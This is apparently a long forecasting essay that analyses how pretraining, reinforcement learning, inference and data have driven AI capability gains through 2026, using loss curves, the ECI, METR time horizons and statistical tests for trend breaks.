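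The table also helps explain what went wrong with Orion in late 2024, since OpenAI released that model as GPT-4.5. Its loss fell and its capability rose by 10 points, equivalent to about two doublings of the time horizon. But o1 gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o with no change in loss, and GPT-4.5 was far more expensive to run than GPT-4o. Pretraining still worked, but it had become a poor use of additional money. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so we still don't know whether its loss fell as much as the scaling laws predicted.

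Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, and their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

These comparisons involve a handful of models that their developers chose to build. A regression can use more of them and estimate an average. In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose files anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model on text from after all the models' training data ended, corrected for differences in how they divide text into tokens, and fitted

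ECI = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The coefficient *c* estimates how fast capability rises at a fixed loss. It was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier overall rose by 13.3 points a year, so improvement at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores.

Lower loss therefore accounts for roughly half of the progress, far more than pretraining contributed between GPT-4o and o3. The two results are compatible because OpenAI was adding a new driver to an almost unchanged base, while the open-weight developers were improving both. The regression may misjudge the split, because developers who can afford better pretraining can usually afford more reinforcement learning too, so *b* includes some of the effect of reinforcement learning. Ivanov also doubts that the result applies to closed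 models.

### Reinforcement learning or inference

Reinforcement learning and inference compute account for the gains that pretraining loss can't explain, but dividing those gains between the two is harder. Toby Ord has argued that recent gains came mostly from inference. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers at a given length, and it can also make it worthwhile for the model to reason for longer. Ord counts the improvement from longer reasoning as a gain from inference, because the developer or user must pay for it at every use.

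Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on competition mathematics fit this view. Its score rose from 22% to 58% solely because it was allowed 64,000 tokens of reasoning, while its parameters stayed the same.

But the model could only use 64,000 tokens well because it had been trained to. Suppose, with invented figures, that the same model before reinforcement learning would have scored 19% with short answers and 24% with 64,000 tokens. The total gain from both changes is 39 points. If we add reinforcement learning first, we attribute 3 points to it and 36 to inference. If we add inference first, we attribute 5 points to it and 34 to reinforcement learning. Most of the gain requires both changes, so the arithmetic can't determine how to divide it between them.

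Ord's way of counting is better for questions about cost, since it identifies the part of a gain that someone has to keep paying for. It is less suitable for predicting what would happen if reinforcement learning stalled. More inference compute would still help, but developers couldn't expect another improvement like the one from GPT-4o to o3, which depended on training the model to use that compute.

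### Why capability did not jump with the loss

If lower loss always raised capability as much as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the 0.12 drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026 would have raised the ECI by about 42 points in nine months, compared with about 12 on Epoch's frontier trend of 16.6 points a year. A rise that large should have been easy to see, but METR sees no break in the ECI, or in its own capability index, that matches the break in OpenAI's loss.

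Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ both in the quality of their pretraining and in how well they turn additional output tokens into better results. Both the ECI and METR's index let models use output tokens flexibly, so a developer can raise its scores by improving token use while the loss stays flat. At OpenAI, the balance between pretraining and token use has shifted over time.

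On this account, better use of tokens raised scores in 2024 and 2025, and better pretraining drove much of the gain in 2026. The index stayed on its trend even though its main driver changed. Slower gains from reinforcement learning could have offset faster gains from pretraining, because a laboratory that moves researchers and computers to pretraining has fewer for reinforcement learning. But the offset must have been large, and the note presents it only as a possibility. One could test this account by giving OpenAI's models from 2025 and 2026 the same tasks with the same small allowance of tokens. If METR's researchers are right, the newer models should lead by more than they do when tokens are plentiful.

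Some of the gap may come from how it was measured. GPT-4.5's 10-point gain is a single observation, and a given fall in loss on code need not add the same number of points everywhere on the scale. The frontier index also takes the best model from any company, while the loss record covers only OpenAI's models, so another company's model can lead the index in a year when OpenAI's improve faster than usual.

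### Three accounts of the 2026 acceleration

Even if the loss record is sound, it doesn't explain why pretraining improved so quickly. One possible reason is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

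The doubling is uncertain, because different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Readers can't check the 80%. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings.

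A pseudonymous late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) suggests another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration: large-scale reinforcement learning may have sped up both OpenAI and Anthropic, with Anthropic adopting it later. The comment tracks each company's capability frontier separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor. Kaplan's figures lend this explanation some support, since Anthropic gained only 10 points across three models with the same loss, compared with OpenAI's 22. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI help dominated in late 2025.

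Reinforcement learning can't explain a fall in pretraining loss, though. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. If help from AI were the main cause at both companies, it would be odd for the effect on loss to be so much weaker at Anthropic, where METR found good evidence of such help.

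That difference is easier to explain if two years of delayed pretraining work at OpenAI took effect at once. From 2024, reinforcement learning offered a better return than pretraining, so OpenAI had reason to build new reasoning models on base models no better than GPT-4's. Meanwhile, data, model designs and computers could improve without lowering the loss of any released model. GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI could reach a lower loss in early 2025 than that of the models it chose to release at the end of the year. Once OpenAI returned to pretraining, it could use all these improvements within a few months. Anthropic had less to catch up on because it had never paused pretraining to the same extent.

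The shape of the curve may also be a measurement artefact, as Ord suspects. Recent models have trained on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their improvement as predictors of text in general. Ivanov's results weaken this objection somewhat. The open-weight models' losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection were strongly correlated, and choosing one over another hardly changed the main estimate. But this doesn't rule out a sudden increase in the share of code in OpenAI's training data. Anthropic's curve doesn't help settle whether the shape is an artefact, because Anthropic also measured loss on its own code.

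Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, are another source of error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its published losses may not correct for that. Suppose the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code as well as before would then have a loss of 0.95 instead of 0.90, because each token carries more of the text. Such a change could have hidden real progress after GPT-4. It is a less likely cause of the 2026 fall, because a new tokenizer would have to divide the code into 12.5% more tokens to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.80 alone.

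Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, and the size of the fall supports him. Delayed work seems to be the best explanation for the contrast between the flat stretch and the sudden drop, with AI help also contributing. Nobody outside the companies can yet measure how much AI help contributed, but it matters a great deal for forecasting 2027. If OpenAI has been working through a backlog, the rate should fall back once the backlog is gone, whereas if AI help is the cause, the rate should hold or rise as the models improve. Starting from a loss of 0.80, a year at the old rate would bring the loss to 0.78, and a year at the new rate would bring it to 0.64.

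### Data, methods and compute within pretraining

Pretraining itself combines several drivers, since a lower loss can come from more compute, better text or a better training method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of text and method by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They then paired recipes and text from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, and trained models on these pairings using up to 10¹⁹ operations.

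Comparing the models by loss wouldn't work, because each model best predicts text that resembles its training data. The study instead compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At the largest scale, six years of improvements in training text made training 12 times as efficient, while six years of improvements in training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were nearly independent, and adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

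Together, the improvements multiply to about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. Better text accounts for about two thirds of that on a logarithmic scale, which is the right scale for gains that multiply. Ho and colleagues estimate a much higher rate, sixfold a year, but their estimate covers everything that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability, including reinforcement learning.

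Patel and Han warn against applying their split to frontier models. Chinchilla, in 2022, used nearly 60,000 times as much compute as their largest runs. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one can absorb mediocre text and still benefit from the useful parts. Many improvements in method also help keep very large runs stable and affordable, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. The result is therefore good evidence that data was an important driver of public pretraining progress, but weak evidence that data's share was two-thirds at the frontier. The public recipes and text also end in 2025, before the fall in OpenAI's loss.

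Compute has probably contributed less to recent gains than its cost suggests. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Anyone who infers the contribution of compute from them will overstate it and understate the contribution of better data and methods.

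### What a forecaster can attribute

A forecaster can say with some confidence that nearly all of the improvement in OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came after pretraining, because the loss barely changed while capability rose a great deal. Only a large measurement error would overturn that. The same claim about the whole industry would be too strong, because the loss of Anthropic's models kept falling and perhaps half of open-weight developers' progress came from better pretraining.

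Reinforcement learning and inference are best treated as one driver when forecasting capability and as two when forecasting cost. Separate percentages for their contributions to capability depend on which is added first, so a forecast that uses these percentages should state the order.

Pretraining's share of progress in 2026 is uncertain. Ivanov's interval implies a range of 25% to 65% for open-weight models, and no equivalent estimate exists for closed frontier models. A forecaster who needs a figure could start with that range and widen it. The cause of the faster pretraining gains is even less certain, so it is safer to treat a backlog, AI-assisted research and a measurement artefact as separate scenarios than to average them into one rate.

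Companies could narrow these ranges by publishing the training compute behind each loss figure, scores under a fixed token limit, and losses on a common set of texts. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and oaoage reports that it favours several measures over loss alone, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan's reasons are that a developer can change its loss figure by altering the training set-up or the test format, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how loss can misrepresent capability: a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text, however capable it is. If companies do adopt limits based on loss, forecasters will have to trust later figures less than the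 ones OpenAI published in November.

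## Testing whether the capability trend broke

A driver of AI progress can speed up or slow down without capability doing the same. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster in 2026 while the capability indices stayed roughly on trend, so a forecaster has to test the capability trend separately. Judging by eye from a chart can mislead, because with only twenty or so points, a few late ones above the line can look like a break in the trend. The test needs a measure of capability, a rule for which models to include, several candidate curves, and a way to compare those curves on data not used to fit them.

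### Which models count

The measure has to cover models from well before and well after the suspected break, which usually means the ECI or the time horizon.

Counting every release would mix flagship models with small, cheap ones, and the trend's slope would partly reflect which sizes companies chose to sell. The usual rule is to keep only models that set a record on release. That leaves few, unevenly spaced data points, so a run of minor upgrades gives one period extra weight. The data also have gaps because METR lacks the capacity to test some releases.

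Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four ways of preparing the data. One kept only the models that set a record, and another kept only the mainline numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a score based on the records, either holding the score at the latest record until the next one or drawing a straight line between them. The main conclusions held under all four.

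### Bends, jumps and extra parameters

Segmented regression fits a line that may bend once:

*y* = *a* + *b* *t* + *c* max(0, *t* − *τ*)

Capability *y* rises by *b* points a year before the date *τ* and by *b* + *c* afterwards. A program tries many values of *τ* and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors (RSS). This captures a change in slope but not a jump in level, because the two lines must meet at *τ*. Fitting two separate lines allows for both.

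A more flexible curve never fits worse, so a close fit alone proves little. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for flexibility:

BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of models and *k* is the number of values the analyst had to estimate. The shape with the lowest BIC is the best by this measure. In the ECI scores Epoch AI published as of 1 September 2026, 18 models set an overall record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fitting all three shapes to those 18 models gives the following results.

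| Shape | Values estimated | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 167 | 46 |
| One line with a bend | 4 | 31 | 21 |
| Two lines, with a jump at the first reasoning model | 5 | 19 | 16 |

Each extra fitted value adds a penalty of ln 18, or 2.9 points. The straight line has fewer fitted values, so its penalty is six to nine points lower, but it still scores much worse than the jump or the bend. The gap between those two is much smaller, so these data favour a jump without settling the matter. They also barely narrow down when the bend happened, because GPT-4 is the only record before February 2024 and any date in the 11 months between GPT-4's release and then fits equally well.

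The BIC assumes independent errors, so it overstates the evidence here. Each record has to beat the last one, and neighbouring models share methods, so 18 record-setting models provide less information than 18 unrelated measurements would.

### Predicting the models that came later

The BIC also scores a curve on the same data used to fit it. Expanding-window cross-validation instead tests how well the curve predicts later data. The analyst fits the curve to the models available at an early date, predicts the later ones and records the errors, then adds the next model to the fit and repeats until the data run out.

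For example, the five ECI records up to June 2024 rose by 2.3 points a year. Extending that trend gives 129.2 for 12 September and 129.8 for 17 December. The models released on those days, o1-mini and o1, scored 136.6 and 142.7. The root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses, is √((7.4² + 12.9²)/2), or 10.5 points.

Two separate lines would have done no better in that window, since nobody had yet released a reasoning model to fit the second line to. Cross-validation shows which curve's forecasts recover fastest once the new models begin to arrive, but not which curve could have predicted a new driver in advance.

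Epoch AI used this method with eight curves. Before comparing them, it chose the error over the following six months as its main measure. The first window ended in June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for the time horizon.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *a* + *bt* | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Can jump and change when reasoning models arrive |
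| Piecewise linear | One line, with a bend if the BIC supports it | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t₀*)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Rises, at a rate that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
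| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t₀* − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t₀* |

Epoch checked whether the ranking depended on a few observations by dropping one model at a time, or a tenth of the days, and rerunning the comparison. Any curve that overtook the winner in at least 5% of these trials also counted among the best. Epoch calls this an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

### What Epoch found

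The study covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Progress on the first three had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting separate trends to reasoning and conventional models, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. But on any one measure, several of the steadily accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

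That uncertainty matters more for a forecast than it did for the test, because two straight lines imply a new constant pace, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies a pace that keeps rising. The data up to April 2026 could not rule out either curve.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. This result is consistent with reinforcement learning having caused the break elsewhere, since any break it caused should be smaller under those conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real break.

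In the update with data to September 2026, the ECI line for frontier reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for conventional models rises by 6. Where the lines overlap, in September 2024, the reasoning line is 4.7 points higher, equivalent to about one doubling of the time horizon. Extended to the end of 2026, the reasoning line reaches 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model, while the conventional line reaches 147.

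The pace within the reasoning era has been fairly even. The frontier gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and 15.0 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No later model in the data had beaten that record by September, but a gap of 12 weeks is not unusual, since the next record after o1 took almost 15 weeks.

An earlier Epoch AI estimate puts the break at a different date, April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. By that estimate, growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90%. Part of the difference in dates may come from the shape of the curve, because a line that can change slope but not jump has to steepen before o1's release to reach o1's score. However, progress among conventional models had also sped up, which shows how much the analysis depends on GPT-4.

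### The weight of one old model

Among conventional models, Claude 3 Opus came almost a year after GPT-4 and scored only 0.3 points higher. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, a line fitted to the record-setting conventional models rises by nearly 11 points a year. Leaving out GPT-4 therefore changes the comparison from 14 versus 6 points a year to 14 versus 11. For the overall frontier, leaving out GPT-4 cuts the BIC advantage of two lines over one from 30 points to 4.

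A good reason to keep GPT-4 is that it was the best model in the world for nearly a year. Scores from older models can also help check whether the slow stretch was real. In the data behind Epoch's April 2024 estimate, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 in February 2024, a gain of 4 points a year. But starting three months earlier, with Google's GLaM at 109, raises the average to 8 points a year. Scores this old are also very uncertain. GPT-4's interval, for example, runs from 115 to 133.

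The claim that progress has been faster since early 2024 than in the two years before still holds after these changes, but the ECI alone no longer supports the claim that reasoning models improve more than twice as fast as conventional ones. If reinforcement learning stalled, progress could fall back to anywhere from 6 to 11 points a year.

### Time horizons before and after 2024

METR's time horizon provides a second record, going back to 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the historical doubling time at about 210 days, with faster doublings in 2024 and 2025. METR's update of 20 November 2026 gives an even shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

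| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last figure implies doublings almost twice as frequent as the historical average. Epoch itself estimated that time-horizon growth sped up by only 40% in October 2024, which would have shortened the doubling time to 150 days.

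The four rows do not establish four separate accelerations, because the short periods contain few models each and the 2026 figure comes from a different set of tasks. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, but that matches only the recent end of the chart. A reader who compared it with 3.6 months would conclude that hardly anything had changed since 2019.

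The latest readings fit the faster trend. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the length of task that frontier models can finish has doubled three times since Claude Opus 4.5, a year earlier, or once every four months. Forty hours is also the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. Readings at this length are rough, however, because METR had few very long tasks and, as Cotra noted in March, had to guess how long people would need for them more often than it did for shorter ones.

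Errors in human timings can create a false break in the trend only if they grow or shrink with task length. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. Multiplying every horizon by the same number in that range would raise the whole line by about half a doubling without changing its slope.

The easy stretch from 2 to 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found could have a similar effect, but it came too early to explain the later speed-up well. GPT-4 was already in this range in 2023, and working backwards from Claude Opus 4.5 with ryan_greenblatt's doubling times suggests that frontier models passed 30 minutes in the second half of 2024. Correcting for the easy stretch should therefore make progress before the break look slower and the acceleration look larger.

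### Tasks that a program can check

The measures test similar things, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general speedup. Epoch warns that the three measures that show a clear break concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies have worked hardest and where a program can check the answers. A finding that reinforcement learning sped up progress on tasks that suit it may not apply to other tasks.

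Models failed to design useful evaluations and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did on the judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November. These results show that models lag on these tasks, but testing whether their judgment is also improving more slowly requires repeating the tests over several generations of models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also has evidence about the rate, from data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam finds that this gap is growing, which means that the trends differ as well as the levels. OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies.

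The record covers only four months at one company, and employees may hand over messier work as models improve, which would hold down the measured horizon. Still, the record is the best available reason to doubt that the break extends to ordinary research work. Until longer records of this kind exist, forecasters who use the 14-point slope should specify that their forecasts are about checkable tasks.

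### A scale with no natural unit

Whether a trend bends can depend on the scale. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added about seven hours when measured in time, more than all earlier progress combined. On the ECI, the same step added five points, which looks unremarkable. Neither scale is wrong, and an analyst could straighten almost any rising curve by stretching one part of the ECI and squeezing another.

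ECI points are spaced so that each extra point changes the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. But this depends on the index's statistical model being right across the whole range, and the two slopes come from different parts of it. The record-setting conventional models score between 126 and 138, and the reasoning models between 137 and 162. If points were easier to gain above 137, reasoning models would seem to improve faster even at an unchanged pace. The time horizon is somewhat less exposed to this problem because it is measured in human working time, although its scale is also uneven in places.

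The evidence for a jump in capability is much stronger than the evidence for a change in slope. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 and the best conventional model scored 135.2. Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order leaves o1 ahead, so the conclusion that a better kind of model had arrived does not depend on the unit.

### One driver adopted at two dates

Combining several companies into one frontier trend can make it hard to see when each company's pace changed. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

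Suppose two companies each gain 7 points a year before they adopt a new driver and 14 points a year afterwards. The first adopts it at the start of 2024 and the second at the start of 2026. Their average score rises by 7 points a year, then 10.5, then 14. Analysts may look for a second cause because the average accelerates twice, but the same driver caused both accelerations. If the first company stays ahead, the frontier trend breaks only once, in 2024.

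Epoch's September data allow a rough check. The table shows how much each company's best ECI score rose in the 12 months to 1 September.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.9 | 21.0 | 11.7 |
| Google | 12.5 | 18.7 | 11.3 |
| Anthropic | 8.9 | 14.4 | 18.0 |

OpenAI and Google made their largest gains in the year reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic made its largest gains later. This supports nostalgebraist's dates, though Anthropic's rise looks more gradual than a single doubling. Differences of two or three points mean little, because each score is uncertain by about that much.

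Comparing how long each company took to cover the same stretch of the index avoids assuming that a point represents the same amount of progress at every level. OpenAI took 233 days to get from about 142 to 150, and Anthropic took 273. From 150 to about 162, OpenAI took 259 days and Anthropic took 197. Anthropic therefore sped up relative to OpenAI. However, it covered both stretches after OpenAI, when it could learn from what had worked for others.

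### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 instead attributes Anthropic's speed-up to AI accelerating the research itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR compared progress on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

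Whether the trend broke is less certain from public scores alone. Anthropic's models gained 12.9 ECI points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then 22.4 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. Ending the comparison 12 days earlier, at Claude Opus 4.8, lowers the second rate to 16.4 points a year, or 1.3 times the first. Todd had warned about this kind of evidence earlier in the year, when a jump on agentic tasks was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute.

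In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at the release of Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change in pace. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, and including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't repeat the test without access to those models.

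Anthropic's late adoption of reinforcement learning could account for some of the difference. If its earlier progress was slow for a leading company, doubling it is less remarkable. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons the true acceleration might be lower. When METR includes other developers' models, its estimate drops to 1.4. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

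But Anthropic's public baseline was 12.9 points a year, compared with 14 for the reasoning-model trend. Catching up with the industry's pace would have raised Anthropic's rate by about a tenth, well short of METR's interval. Late adoption could still have produced a temporary burst, with Anthropic quickly making gains that had taken others longer. METR also thinks AI help mattered less in late 2025 than it does now, so the two explanations may apply to different months.

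Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to speed up improvements in methods to double the rate of capability growth. That growth comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute supplies a third of the growth and keeps its old pace, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and if it supplies half, three times as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

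Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, so Cotra suggests that the required increase in labour is now nearer ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

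The match supports METR's account, but only weakly, because staff estimated their own productivity and the calculation assumes the doubling it is meant to support. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so a tenfold gain would have to come from helping researchers rather than replacing them.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. If Anthropic was mainly adopting a known driver late, its pace should settle near the industry's 14 points a year. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic should stay well above that rate, and other companies that use similar systems in their research should begin to exceed it too.

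## The limits of one driver and the record of the overall trend

Forecasters who expect AI progress to slow can usually point to a limit on its current driver, while those who expect it to continue can point to earlier limits that engineers got around. Both groups may have their facts right. Weighing their arguments requires knowing when the current limit will start to slow progress and how likely it is that another driver will take over by then.

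### When reinforcement learning meets the total

Reinforcement learning is a good example because developers started with so little of it. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) compared the growth of reinforcement learning compute with that of total training compute. OpenAI appeared to have trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, and released o3 four months after o1. Total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning compute is part of that total, so its growth must eventually slow to the total's rate.

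If reinforcement learning uses compute *R* and grows by a factor *g* each year, while the total *T* grows by a factor *G*, they meet after

*t* = log(*T*/*R*) / (log *g* − log *G*) years

A quantity that grows tenfold every four months grows 1,000-fold in a year. If it is catching up with one that grows fourfold a year, the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 250 each year, or about 2.4 orders of magnitude.

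OpenAI had not published *R*, so Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1, an open model with scores close to o1's. It estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10²⁶. Those figures give a 167-fold gap, or 2.2 steps, which closes in 11 months. A developer that reserves half its compute for pretraining reaches the limit about six weeks sooner. If the 11 months start at o1's full release in December 2024, reinforcement learning should have reached the limit in the autumn of 2025. The table gives the number of months under other assumptions.

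| Growth in reinforcement learning compute | Total is 10 times larger | 100 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 3 months | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Tenfold every 4 months | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Tenfold every 5 months | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Tenfold every year | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting size. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used 20% as much compute as its pretraining, whereas Khatri and colleagues gave 3.75% for the closely related R1-Zero. A fivefold error in the starting size moves the date by less than four months. The estimate of the growth rate comes from one pair of models and a chart whose axis OpenAI never fully explained.

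When the two meet, growth in reinforcement learning compute drops from three tenfold increases a year to 0.6. If each tenfold increase adds the same capability, the yearly gain from this compute falls by four fifths. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1 after one tenfold increase, which works out to nearly 20 points a year at the old pace and about 4 at the new one. This calculation attributes the whole gain to compute, so the real drop should be smaller. Epoch AI acknowledged that better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slowed. It also said that scaling could stall early, for example because of a shortage of suitable problems or a heavy overhead of experiments.

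### A one-time catch-up

On this reading, the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale. A developer can catch up only once, so the trend should then return to its old slope from a higher starting point (a level shift). ryan_greenblatt thought in August 2025 that the data were consistent with a single bump at o3's release, followed by progress closer to the historical rate.

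In that analysis, the time horizon doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days from January to early August 2025, for a total of 3.6 doublings. At the historical rate of one doubling every 210 days, it would have doubled 2.8 times. The bump therefore added 0.8 doublings, or about six months of progress at the old rate. If the catch-up then ended, every later milestone would arrive about six months earlier than on the old trend, with no further speedup.

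Data from 2026 can test the catch-up forecast, which predicted a return to the historical rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. The historical rate implied 16 hours a year later, and the faster 2025 rate implied 31 hours. The latest models reach about 40 hours. This estimate is rough, but it is more than one doubling above the catch-up forecast. The ECI frontier did not slow in 2026 either.

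Reinforcement learning may still have hit its limit on schedule. Outsiders cannot check, because the companies do not publish its share of training compute and benchmark scores do not reveal it. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, for example, first trained on examples written by another reasoning model, then scored well after reinforcement learning that used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining. The mistake was to assume that nothing else would speed up. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in February 2026, just when the convergence calculation would have led a forecaster to expect a slowdown. nostalgebraist's dates suggest another reason the frontier kept rising. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year or more after OpenAI, its own catch-up would have continued after OpenAI's had ended.

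The pretraining surge may also be a catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, cites a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the model code-named Spud brought together two years of research. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in the loss curve, so gw treats a research backlog as the default explanation. If so, the flat years and the surge should be averaged together, which gives a fall in loss of only about 0.03 a year since GPT-4. That average is a fifth of the recent rate and would be a better guide to what pretraining can sustain.

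### Text, chips and the cost of use

The formula *C* ≈ 6*ND* gives a rough date for running out of text. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations to train. A developer starting from 10²⁶ operations and growing fourfold a year would run out of text in four years. One that trains smaller models on 200 tokens per parameter would run out in under two and a half. Developers can keep scaling after either date by reusing text or improving it. The twelvefold efficiency gain that Patel and Han attributed to better text between 2019 and 2025 is about 1.5-fold a year.

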